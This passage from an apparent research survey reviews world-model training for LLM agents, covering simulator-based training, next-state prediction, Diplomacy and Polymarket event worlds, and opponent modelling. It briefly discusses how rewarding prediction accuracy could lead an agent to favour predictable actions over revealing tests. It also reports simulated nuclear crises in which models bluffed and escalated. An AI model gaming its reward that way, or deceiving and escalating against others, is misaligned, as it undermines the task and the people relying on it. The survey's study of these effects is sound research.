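A world model can also stand in for the real environment while an agent trains. The Qwen team's test of this is the paper's best evidence that the quality of predictions matters. The team trained the finished 35-billion-parameter model on 4,000 simulated office environments. With the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model as the simulator, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model that predicts environments less well (50.8 against 58.7 on the team's prediction benchmark), the agent reached only 66.7 and 47.8.

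But agents don't necessarily learn the most from the most realistic simulator. For web search, the team had the world model invent fictional worlds and told it to leave complete answers out of the short summaries in its search results. An agent trained in these worlds scored 50.3 on WideSearch, compared with 45.6 for one trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine. The live engine's summaries often contained the answer, so the agent that used it learned to open fewer pages (from 2.5 per task down to 1.5), while the agent in the fictional worlds learned to open more (4.0). This is another case of objective mismatch, but here it helped the agent, because the simulator made it practise a skill it lacked.

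An event forecaster could not serve as the simulator, because it gives the probability of an outcome and a simulator has to respond to whatever the agent does next.

### Experiments with better controls

Smaller experiments have some of the controls that the Qwen test lacks. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), or RWML, has a model attempt each training task several times and then practise predicting what followed each of its actions. An embedding model, which assigns similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings, compares the prediction with the real result. The reward is 1 if the two are close enough and 0 otherwise. The method doesn't use expert examples or information about whether the attempts succeeded.

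The tests were ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks such as finding a mug and heating it, and τ²-Bench, where the agent talks with a simulated customer and uses software tools to solve the customer's problem. Prediction training alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-Bench from 31.9% to 38.8%.

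For comparison, the researchers trained a copy on the same data for the same amount of time but rewarded it only for using the right format. It reached 15.1% and 32.2%, hardly better than no training, so the model didn't improve merely by seeing the environment or learning to format its answers. The improvement could still be an effect of difficult practice in general, because the copy probably stopped learning early. Format is easy to learn, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce once all the answers in a group earn the same reward.

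RWML also helped when followed by ordinary agent training (reinforcement learning on task success). Compared with that training alone, adding RWML first raised scores from 81.0% to 87.9% on ALFWorld and from 38.0% to 43.7% on τ²-Bench. These gains matter more than the earlier ones because developers will train agents on tasks anyway. The 5.7-point gain on τ²-Bench is almost three times the variation between runs, which is about 2 points.

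The trained models mostly seem to have learned what they could and couldn't do. On ALFWorld, invalid or wasteful actions fell from 59% to 39% of all actions. On τ²-Bench, invalid tool calls, such as those to tools that don't exist, fell from 25% to 9%. In the server example, this would be like learning which commands work on that machine, which a model can't learn from questions about oil prices.

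Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, combine prediction with agent training from the start. While the model learns from its rewards, it also learns to predict the text that followed its actions. This needs no extra attempts at the tasks and adds about 2% to training time. On ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 77.9% of the time after co-training, compared with 70.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On WebShop, a simulated online store, co-training raised the success rate from 60.6% to 68.6%.

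They ran controls to test whether the link between action and result matters or whether any additional text would work as well. In one, they shuffled the records so that each action came with the result of a different action. The model saw the same actions and results, but the pairs no longer contained information about which action caused which result. In another, they replaced the results with random tokens.

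| Training | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| With correct results | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| With shuffled results | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| With random tokens | 69.8 | 60.8 |

Shuffling removed about three-quarters of the gain on ALFWorld and over 90% on WebShop, so most of the benefit came from learning which action leads to which reply, rather than what replies generally look like. This is the most relevant result for event forecasting, which leaves out the agent's actions. The comparison isn't exact, because a forecaster still learns true relations between evidence and outcomes, while shuffled records contain hardly any. But it suggests that prediction practice helps an agent mainly by teaching it about its own actions.

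The gains were larger where ordinary training struggled. A small Llama model that almost never completed a WebShop purchase reached only 4.0% success with reinforcement learning alone, but 62.2% with co-training. Predicting replies gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt fails. Some of the benefit also carried over to a new environment, though success rates there were very low. Models trained only on ALFWorld succeeded on 10.8% of WebShop tasks with co-training and 5.7% without it. Lu and colleagues note that their method trains models to predict only one step ahead and that their tasks are fairly simple.

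### Copying replies word for word

Whether co-training helps can depend on the penalty used for prediction errors. When Lu and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy, success fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, below the results without any prediction training. The cause is the unpredictable part of the environment's replies, such as product names and random strings. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually came next, cross-entropy pushes it towards that token with strength 1 − p, which is greatest for the tokens the model least expected. Lu and colleagues instead use a penalty with strength p(1 − p), which is weak for those tokens, and stop training on a token once its probability exceeds 20%.

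For example, a model might give a probability of 0.1% to a digit in an order number and 20% to the word "failed" in a server's reply. Cross-entropy pushes with strength 0.999 on the digit and 0.8 on "failed", so it pushes harder on the token that is useless to the agent. The alternative pushes with strength 0.001 on the digit and 0.16 on "failed", which is 160 times harder on the useful token.

Supervised fine-tuning on replies did even worse when no agent training followed. In the RWML experiments, a copy of the model trained to reproduce the real replies in the same data, without reasoning, fell from 13.0% to 2.8% on ALFWorld and from 31.9% to 27.9% on τ²-Bench. It also lost 10.1 points on a version of the MMLU general knowledge test, compared with 2.4 for RWML. Agent training afterwards repaired most of the damage, but the ALFWorld result (80.4%) was no better than with agent training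 alone (81.0%).

Cross-entropy can work in other settings, though. *ECHO* (Shrivastava et al., 2026) adds it to the reinforcement learning of terminal agents, as an extra loss on the tokens that the terminal printed. The paper reports that agents learn faster than with reinforcement learning alone and solve roughly twice as many Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks on the first attempt. The method also gives much of the benefit of expert demonstrations without needing any. Terminal output may suit cross-entropy better than shop pages do, because much of it follows from the command and the state of the machine.

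*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains the policy on next-state prediction as a warm-up, using data from an agent that tries other actions starting from expert demonstrations. In its own tests on ALFWorld, imitating the experts gave 78.1% success on familiar kinds of room and 64.1% on new ones, and adding prediction raised these to 82.8% and 70.3%. The gains were much smaller when the RWML paper reran the comparison. Imitation alone gave 84.9% and 77.6%, and adding prediction gave 85.6% and 78.1%. The rerun was by a competing group with less reason to tune the method, but its imitation baseline was stronger, so part of the original gain may have made up for weak imitation training.

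*Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) also reran the method, but used records of the model's own attempts instead of an expert's, to compare it fairly with methods that have no expert data. Such replications can differ a good deal from the original. Self-play fine-tuning, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, likewise teaches the agent a world model in particular domains before its reinforcement learning begins.

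Several of these experiments use ALFWorld, so the benefit of prediction can be compared across them, although their training details differ. Each row compares two versions from the same study.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Without prediction (%) | With prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWML, no agent training | 7 billion | 13.0 | 32.6 |
| RWML, then agent training | 7 billion | 81.0 | 87.9 |
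| Early Experience, as rerun by RWML's researchers | 7 billion | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| Co-training with GRPO | 1.5 billion | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| Co-training with GRPO | 7 billion | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| Co-training with GiGPO, a stronger algorithm | 7 billion | 90.8 | 91.8 |

The benefit shrinks as the baseline improves. This is partly because a score of 90% leaves little room for improvement, but it also fits the idea that agent training alone teaches much of the same knowledge. RWML also found that on the harder τ²-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model could not use what it had learned about the environment to make better decisions, while stronger models could. Prediction training seems to help most when a model is capable enough to use its predictions but has not yet learned how the environment works from its rewards.

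### Predicting a result before testing it

*WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to design molecules that score well on five properties, such as how easy they are to synthesise. The agent predicts each molecule's values for these properties before sending it to a program that calculates them. The reward combines the molecule's score with the accuracy of the prediction.

With a budget of 3,000 molecules, an agent based on an 8-billion-parameter model found a best molecule scoring 4.071 on average without predictions and 4.329 with them. The full method, which adds reinforcement learning and a different search procedure, reached 4.385. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from instructing an untrained model to predict first, and the remaining 0.056 is smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence about making predictions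 when choosing molecules, and provides little evidence about training. Predictions slightly lowered the score of an older 7-billion-parameter model when it proposed molecules in one go (3.935 with predictions, 3.966 without).

Rewarding an agent for predicting its own results also gives it an incentive to choose predictable ones. Suppose the reward is the average of a molecule's score and the accuracy of the agent's prediction, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A molecule that scores 0.6 and is predicted perfectly earns 0.8, while a better molecule that scores 0.7 and is predicted with an accuracy of 0.7 earns only 0.7. Li and colleagues' agent still found better molecules than its rivals, so this incentive did not prevent good results in practice. But an agent managing a server could learn to prefer commands whose results it already knows over a test that would reveal the fault.

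### Prime Intellect's test on web search

These methods should work best where the environment's replies follow rules that a model can learn. Prime Intellect, an AI company that works on training methods for open models, tested this in *True Agents Model the World* (2026) by using the ECHO loss in two contrasting environments. In one, agents write programs in Forth, a programming language that models know poorly. The programs' output is complicated but follows entirely from the code. In the other, agents answer questions by searching the web. Search results have a simple form, but a model can predict their content only if it has already memorised the relevant facts. The company expected prediction training to help with Forth and not to transfer from web search.

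On Forth, prediction training clearly improved a 4-billion-parameter model's results on new and harder problems. Results for GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model, depended heavily on the weight given to the extra loss. At a weight of 0.05, its Forth results began to collapse after about 50 training steps. At 0.005, it usually did better on test problems than a copy trained with reinforcement learning alone, until its results dropped suddenly after about 500 steps, when it had seen each training problem almost ten times. Prime Intellect suspects that the model had begun to overfit, or memorise the training problems, but does not rule out a random crash.

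Prediction training on Forth had mixed effects on other tasks. The small model played the word game Wordle better than it did after reinforcement learning alone. It did worse on a test with many tools in most runs, but better when training limited it to ten turns per problem. Its web search results improved in one set of runs and worsened in another. Prime Intellect attributes these differences to how often each version had learned to look things up, which helps with web search whether or not the model predicts well.

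In web search, prediction training with a low weight at first improved the agent's answers to new questions, contrary to the company's expectation. But when that run continued, its test results fell sharply after about one pass through the training questions while its reward on those questions kept rising, which is the usual sign of overfitting. In the small model's Forth runs, the version trained to predict only program output did not show this pattern after more than 38 passes.

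The early gain may have other explanations. The most successful run was also the only one in which the agent learned to search within web pages, and Prime Intellect concedes that chance may have played a part. Training models to predict tool outputs also made them better at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, most of all when the tool was web search, while reinforcement learning alone had little effect on this. The company therefore suggests that the extra loss restored general abilities that had weakened since pretraining. If so, the agent improved by recovering these abilities rather than by learning to predict what its searches would return.

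Early runs that trained the model only to predict tool outputs, with no reward for the task, made it worse at the tasks, and the company advises against this. RWML's supervised copy failed in the same way. The two experiments in which training on prediction alone improved an agent, one at Qwen and one in RWML, used reinforcement learning and let the model reason before it predicted.

### What this implies for news events

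News events are more like search results than Forth programs. Who becomes Ukraine's prime minister depends on particular people and negotiations, and knowing how one appointment went does little to help predict the next. Some patterns do carry over, such as official processes running late and most proposed laws failing. A model can learn these from many questions, but they are few and weak compared with the rules of a programming language.

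Chance slows learning further. Suppose an event has a 70% probability, and one forecast is 70% while another is 50%. If the event happens, the 70% forecast's Brier score is better by 0.16 (0.09 against 0.25). If it doesn't, its score is worse by 0.24 (0.49 against 0.25). The 70% forecast's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.18. It takes about 84 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. By contrast, a single question can show a model that it wrongly predicted the output of a simple program.

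The web search results also suggest that event questions shouldn't be reused, because a model can memorise their outcomes. Event forecasting has an advantage here, since each question has only one outcome to memorise, whereas a page of search results has thousands of tokens. Prime Intellect's limit of about one pass therefore doesn't carry over directly. Still, the supply of fresh questions limits how much a model can learn about events, while an agent can produce new records of its own actions at any time.

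Agents can improve from prediction training even when replies are hard to predict. In the Qwen team's prediction benchmark, web search was the hardest domain for every model, with a best score of 37.8 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for software engineering. Yet prediction training improved its agent most on the WideSearch benchmark. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, co-training improved answers to search questions by only 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. The Qwen model's grader may explain the difference, since it gave partial credit for realistic and consistent results even when the facts were wrong. The model could then learn what kind of page a query tends to bring up, which is useful for choosing queries, without memorising the pages.

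Event forecasting has no obvious equivalent, because outcome-based training rewards only the accuracy of the forecast. Most explanations for the gains in these experiments do not apply to it. A forecaster doesn't learn which commands are invalid or see the results of its own actions, and seeing those results accounted for most of the gain in the test with shuffled records.

The best remaining argument for transfer is that outcome-based reinforcement learning on events also has the model gather evidence, reason, commit to a prediction and receive a reward for accuracy. Training of this form worked better for agents than copying replies did. The Qwen model's prediction gains spread quickly from terminals to web search, which could mean that it partly learned a general habit of careful prediction. Nobody has separated the effect of that habit from the effect of knowing the environment. The Qwen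 experiment lacked a control that could do this, in which one copy of the checkpoint practises forecasting events for as long as another practises predicting environments. Comparing the two copies on the seven agent benchmarks would show how much of the gain comes from prediction practice of any kind.

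## Tests in worlds with other actors

In most agent tests, the world changes only when the agent acts. A software project doesn't change while the agent reads it, and a mug in ALFWorld stays where the agent put it. According to *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), this is also true of the popular benchmarks WebArena, SWE-bench and OSWorld, which test web browsing, software work and the use of a desktop computer. Benchmarks without this limitation are recent. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduced one in which events happen whether or not the agent acts.

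In markets, politics and negotiations, outcomes also depend on what other people do, so an agent that buys shares, lobbies for a law or bargains with a supplier has to predict their decisions. Event forecasting gives a model practice at this, so if it helps agents at all, it should help them in these settings.

The most detailed test so far is by Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They define an event world as a system that has at least two decision makers, can change even when the agent does nothing, and is known to the agent only through a log of past actions and observations.

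### What others will do and how the world responds

Suppose the agent that runs the online shop wants to sell all its kettles by Friday and considers cutting the price. Its chance of selling out is 20% if a rival shop matches the cut and 80% if the rival doesn't. If there is a 70% chance that the rival matches, the agent's chance of selling out is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%. An agent that knew its customers just as well but put the chance of a match at 20% would estimate the chance of selling out at 68%.

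Ni and colleagues write the general rule as follows, where the sum runs over everything the others might do:

P(result | log, own action) = Σ P(others' actions | log, own action) × P(result | log, everyone's actions)

Training on next-state prediction teaches a model how the world responds once everyone has acted, such as how customers react to the two prices. Predicting whether the rival will match the cut is closer to event forecasting, but not quite the same, because the rival may be reacting to the agent. Old logs show how often the rival cut its price when the agent did, which may differ from how often the agent's cut would cause the rival to follow.

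### Diplomacy and Polymarket

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. In each phase, players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect together. An agent's orders can't influence the others' orders in the same phase, so predicting the others one phase ahead is ordinary event forecasting. In movement phases, units move and fight. In retreat and adjustment phases, players withdraw beaten units or add and remove units, and their orders seldom affect one another.

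Ni and colleagues took 33,279 human games from the website webDiplomacy in which players could not message each other. They kept the 99.7% that a rules engine, a program that applies the game's rules, reproduced exactly. The engine can also compute what would have happened if players had given different orders. The seven-player games contain 940,000 transitions from one board position to the next.

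Their other source is Polymarket, where a share's price between 0 and 1 can be read as the probability of an event. They combined the trades in 4,176 markets into 79 million orders and built 1.02 million one-hour transitions from them. Most transitions start when a trader places a large order, and they treat that trader as the agent. The records don't include the waiting offers that fill each trade, and no engine can compute what a different trade would have done.

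The models answered two versions of each question. In one, they saw the current board or market and the actions everyone was about to take. In the other, they saw only the agent's own action, as a real agent would. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples per world, half from each version. They also tested two commercial models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, at low reasoning effort without fine-tuning. In Diplomacy, a prediction counted as correct only if the whole next board was right. In Polymarket, the models had to predict whether the price would fall, rise or stay the same.

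| Predictor | Actions given | Diplomacy, all phases (%) | Movement phases (%) | Other phases (%) | Polymarket (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Everyone's | 65.1 | 30.8 | 100.0 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Own only | 20.8 | 1.8 | 40.0 | 60.2 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Everyone's | 40.5 | 10.1 | 71.4 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Own only | 7.5 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 48.5 |
| Rule: every given order succeeds | Everyone's | 51.1 | 4.8 | 98.2 | – |
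| Rule: every given order succeeds | Own only | 7.7 | 1.9 | 13.6 | – |

Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 20.8% when it wasn't given the other players' orders. In movement phases, where orders interact most, it predicted 1.8% of boards correctly, no better than a rule that carries out the agent's own orders and leaves everyone else's units where they are.

The 1.8% makes the models look worse than they are, because one wrong order makes the prediction for the whole board count as wrong. If a forecaster predicted each of 20 other units correctly 80% of the time, independently, it would get all 20 right only about 1% of the time. The share of individual orders that a model predicts correctly is more informative. When Ni and colleagues had models predict the other players' orders, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B got 30.7% right and GPT-6-Sol got 20.7%. Always predicting a unit's most common order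 gets 22.6%. DipNet, a program that learned to imitate human players from many more games, got 45.9%. The models could therefore do considerably better, but nobody knows how much better, because people in the same position choose different orders.

More training data mostly helped the models learn the rules. Going from 20,000 to 320,000 transitions raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.7% to 88.4% when the model was given every player's orders, but only from 20.1% to 25.4% when it was given just the agent's. Larger models and longer histories helped little. Telling Qwen3-8B to predict the other players' orders before predicting the board, an explicit forecasting step, raised its accuracy from 20.8% to 22.9%. In a separate set of games with negotiation, access to the players' messages didn't improve the accuracy of a fine-tuned model's board predictions (18.2% with messages,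 18.3% without).

In Polymarket, not knowing the other traders' orders mattered less, because a large order moves the price by itself. Knowing those orders raised the smaller model's accuracy by only about one point when the agent placed a large order, but by about 22 points when it did nothing.

Prices also move with the news. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter system to predict daily price changes on Polymarket and on Kalshi, another prediction market. One part of the system estimates which recent news item will drive the price, and another predicts the change that item would cause. On all the Kalshi test cases, the system predicted the direction correctly 58.9% of the time, compared with 56.4% for GPT-5.5. A larger model, shown the price changes, identified the cases it could explain with a news item.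 On those cases, the system was right 84.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 71.1%. The system reached 89.4% when it used the larger model's choice of news item instead of its own.

The main difficulty is telling beforehand which news will matter. The high scores call for caution because a forecaster can't know in advance which cases will turn out to have an explanation. Only 19% did on Kalshi and 10% on Polymarket. On all Polymarket cases, the system scored 53.5%, worse than several methods that used only past prices. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether it could predict the effects of an agent's own trades, or whether its predictions would earn a profit.

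### Orders that nobody gave

Ni and colleagues also replaced a player's recorded orders with alternatives, such as random legal orders or an order for every unit to hold. They kept the other players' orders fixed and used the rules engine to find the true result. Sometimes the change makes no difference. For example, an army that fails to take a well-defended province usually ends up where it would have been if it had held.

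When the agent's new orders left the board the same, Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board in 59.6% of cases if given only the agent's orders, and in 29.4% if given everyone's. Ni and colleagues explain that a model without the other players' orders has to predict them, and may predict different ones for each plan. The predicted difference between two plans then partly reflects the difference in the opponents' predicted orders. Many of these errors would cancel if the model predicted the same opponents' orders for every plan.

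GPT-6-Sol predicted false changes in 40.4% of cases with only the agent's orders and in 83.3% with everyone's orders, partly because its answers to identical questions varied. It gave the same answer every time in only 3 of 17 groups of identical questions, while the fine-tuned models did so in all 17.

Errors also build up when a model predicts several phases ahead from its own predictions. After five phases, Qwen3-8B's score for individual units was 94.1 out of 100 when it was given everyone's orders and 55.4 when it was given only the agent's.

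### Planning against other players

Ni and colleagues then tested whether plans made inside a model work in the real game. DipNet chose the orders for the agent and for its six opponents. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. From each of 500 starting positions, the agent played once inside the model and once in the real game, run by the rules engine. The researchers also took the agent's orders from inside the model and replayed them in the real game.

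| Success rate with Qwen3-8B as the model | Model sees everyone's orders (%) | Model sees only the agent's orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | 55.6 | 82.8 |
| Same orders replayed in the real game | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| Playing directly in the real game | 65.0 | 65.0 |

When the model had only the agent's orders, plans succeeded about twice as often in the model as in reality, so an agent that trusted it would have been badly overconfident.

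The comparison with the 65.0% for direct play exaggerates the harm. An agent in the real game sees each new board before it chooses its next orders, while the replay follows a list written in advance. Both columns share that handicap, so the 8.4-point gap between 50.6% and 42.2% is a better estimate of how much not knowing its opponents' orders hurts the agent.

In another experiment, the agent chose its orders anew at every movement phase. It considered up to ten sets of orders, used a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 320,000 transitions to predict the board after each, and picked the set with the best predicted result. When the model was given the opponents' actual orders, the agent gained more supply centres as it considered more options, and with ten it did nearly as well as an agent that used the rules engine. When the model was given only the agent's orders, extra options barely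 helped. With up to 32 options, the predicted gain from the chosen orders kept rising while the real gain did not, which is consistent with the optimizer's curse.

Players don't see their opponents' orders in advance, so the good results show how much perfect forecasts of the opponents would help. Training on event forecasting might provide some of that benefit, because it teaches a model to spread its probability over several outcomes. The models in these experiments predicted a single board, so the agent planned against one guess about what the other players would do. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a range of possible actions. In the kettle example, an agent that considered only the most likely response would estimate its chance of selling out at 20% instead of 38%, and might decide against a worthwhile price cut. But probabilities help only if they are roughly right for the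 people involved, and a model trained to forecast elections may be bad at predicting how people play Diplomacy.

### From predicting the game to playing it

The result most favourable to transfer comes from training policies. Ni and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate the agent's orders in successful games, some real and some generated by the world model. They trained two more policies on the same 1,000 real games, but started from a model already trained to predict Diplomacy boards.

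| Training of the policy | Success (%) | Average change in supply centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real games | 47.5 | −0.58 |
| 1,000 imagined games | 43.0 | −0.62 |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined games | 53.5 | −0.29 |
| 2,000 real games | 54.0 | −0.23 |
| 1,000 real games, starting from a world model trained on 20,000 transitions | 55.0 | −0.36 |
| 1,000 real games, starting from a world model trained on 320,000 transitions | 59.5 | −0.04 |
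| DipNet, which supplied the games | 61.0 | 0.24 |

Starting from the better world model raised success from 47.5% to 59.5%, close to the level of the program the policy was imitating. The two world models were the same size and differed only in the amount of training data. Each policy played 200 test games, so the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about five points. The 12-point gain is probably real, but the 7.5-point gain from the weaker world model could be chance. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

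The world model that generated the imagined games received only the agent's orders as input, so it also had to generate the opponents' moves, which it did badly. Even so, adding 1,000 imagined games to 1,000 real ones helped about as much as adding 1,000 more real ones. Imagined games alone were a weaker substitute, with 2,000 of them giving a success rate of only 47.5%.

These results show that practice at predicting a world can help a model act in it, even when the world contains other players, but the benefit may not have come from predicting those players. The policies received neither a map nor a list of legal orders, and any illegal order left the unit where it was. A model that had predicted 320,000 transitions would already have learned the map and how units move. It had also learned from both versions of the question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning the rules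 from the effect of learning how people play.

The opponents also limit the evidence, because DipNet always gives the same orders in the same position and never learns, whereas human rivals adapt. The agents played only Diplomacy, so the Polymarket half of the study doesn't test acting. Most importantly, the models learned from logs of the same game they later played. None of the policies started from a model trained on forecasting questions about the news, so the gain can't be attributed to event forecasting.

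### Training a model to predict its opponent

Two other experiments isolate the prediction of opponents better, though in much simpler games. *EpiAgent* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to bargain over a price and to play a version of Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker. Each player had a hidden personality that shaped how it played. Before every move, the model guessed the other player's personality and used that guess to choose its action. Training alternated between guessing and choosing actions. The reward for a guess was the probability the model gave to the other player's actual next move, assuming the guess was right. The model therefore learned from how well it predicted behaviour, without ever seeing the true personalities.

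The control was a copy that also guessed before acting but was trained only on its actions. Averaged over five opponents, the fully trained model earned 0.321 per game in bargaining and 0.091 in poker, compared with 0.204 and 0.031 for the control. The researchers then changed the fully trained model's guesses. In one bargaining role, it earned 0.009 with random guesses, 0.160 with its own and 0.197 when told the opponent's true personality. In the other role, it did almost as well with random guesses as with its own (0.406 against 0.429). This is the clearest evidence that training a model to predict other actors can make it act better, but the model was tested on the same game and the same kind of opponent it had practised predicting.

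Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found that better play and better forecasts don't always go together. They used a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a round if both players choose the same place, and the hider wins if they choose different places. The opponents were algorithms, so the researchers knew the exact probability of each move.

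A 7-billion-parameter model trained on examples of good choices played better, but its forecasts of the opponent's moves were less accurate than always giving the same probability (mean squared error of 0.131 versus 0.052). In this game, any forecast on the correct side of 50% leads to the same choice.

Training the model directly on the opponent's probabilities cut its error from 0.081 to 0.010 when it was given a description of the kind of algorithm it was facing. When it had to infer this from the game so far, its error was several times larger. Including training examples without the description lowered that error from 0.049 to 0.034. All the forecasts were for recorded games, and Xie and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement led to better play in new ones.

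The researchers measured how much a stronger model, GPT-5.4, benefits from better information about an opponent that tries to outguess it. Such an opponent has a belief about what the model will do next. When GPT-5.4 had to estimate this belief itself, it chose the better option in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers supplied the true belief, it did so in 96.3%. The model could use a correct belief well but struggled to infer one from the opponent's behaviour.

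*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows that forecasts of rivals can also fail when circumstances change. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In every turn, each model forecast its opponent's next move and then chose its own. Payne scored the moves on an escalation scale that runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

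In games without a deadline, Claude won every time and GPT-5.2 lost every time, although GPT-5.2's average forecast error was only slightly larger. Most of GPT-5.2's errors were underestimates of how aggressive its opponents would be. There were only a few such games, and the models differed in much besides their forecasts, so the comparison is more an illustration than a test.

In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won 75% of them, while Claude's success rate dropped to 33%. Because GPT-5.2 had tended to threaten and then hold back in earlier turns, its opponents kept forecasting restraint up to the final turn. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat.

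## Do agents choose better when they have good predictions?

In Payne's simulated crises, every model had to forecast its rival's next move before choosing its own. But an agent repairing a server can restart it without predicting what the restart will do, and even if it makes a prediction, it can misread or ignore the prediction. Better predictions can therefore help an agent only to the extent that it uses them. Several research groups have tested how much predictions help by giving them to agents and counting how many more tasks the agents complete.

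### Agents with a perfect simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that can read images a tool for testing an action before taking it. In the agent tasks, the tool was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, walking to a target in a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. At each step, the agent could act in the environment or test an action in the copy. Qian and colleagues compared these agents with agents that didn't know about the copy.

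| Model | Tasks in which it used the copy (%) | Success without access (%) | Success with access (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66 | 42 | 38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 |

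Access to perfect predictions made six models less successful, left one unchanged, and helped two by a point or two. Judging by the usage rates, each model attempted 684 tasks, so each change has a standard error of two to three points. Most of the individual losses could be due to chance, but the average loss of about three points across the nine models probably isn't.

Many of the models hardly used the copy. Frequent use didn't help either. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task and lost the most. GPT-4o's result suggests that having the tool may do harm even when the agent doesn't use it. GPT-4o used the copy in 18% of tasks, and its overall success rate fell by four points. If the whole loss came from those tasks, its success rate in them must have fallen by more than 20 points. The extra instructions may have distracted it in the other tasks.

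Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify why simulations helped or hurt. When they helped, they mostly improved the agent's plan or its grasp of the situation. When they hurt, the agent often kept simulating and replanning without making progress, or misread the simulated result. Agents that ran more simulations failed more often, though this may partly be because agents use the simulator when they are already stuck. Making every agent simulate before acting lowered average success on all four tasks.

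The models made a different mistake on questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator. They tended to use it to illustrate the answer they already favoured, and it could produce a plausible scene that matched the answer even if the answer was wrong. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possible answers and checking which one fits the picture best.

The published test procedure may explain some of the losses in the agent tasks, because it counts each simulated action towards the agent's step limit. An agent that simulates every move has only half as many real moves. The models tested are also fairly old. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gained, and later models may use a simulator better.

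### Showing only confident predictions

In practice, world models make errors that can mislead an agent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, try to prevent this by hiding doubtful predictions. In their system, WorldEvolver, the agent first drafts an action. A world model then predicts the environment's reply, using records of up to five similar past actions and a list of rules drawn from its earlier errors. The agent sees the prediction only if the model's confidence passes a threshold, and it can then keep or change its draft. After the real reply arrives, the system stores it and adds a rule if the prediction was wrong. The parameters of both models stay fixed throughout.

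Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If a prediction has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the confidence is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds as high as 99.9999%, so the agent sees only predictions whose tokens the model gave probabilities very close to 1.

The tests used ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text-based game about simple science experiments. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a standard agent solved in at least one of five attempts.

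| Environment and model | No predictions | All predictions | Only confident predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3 | 43.3 | 50.7 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 44.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

Agents did better when doubtful predictions were hidden than when all predictions were shown, both in every row and in all four tests with another type of agent. It is much less certain that filtered predictions are better than none. GPT-5.4-mini did better with them in two of its four tests and worse in the other two. Gemma completed three more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks with them, and its gain on ScienceWorld was larger, but the margins of error overlap even there.

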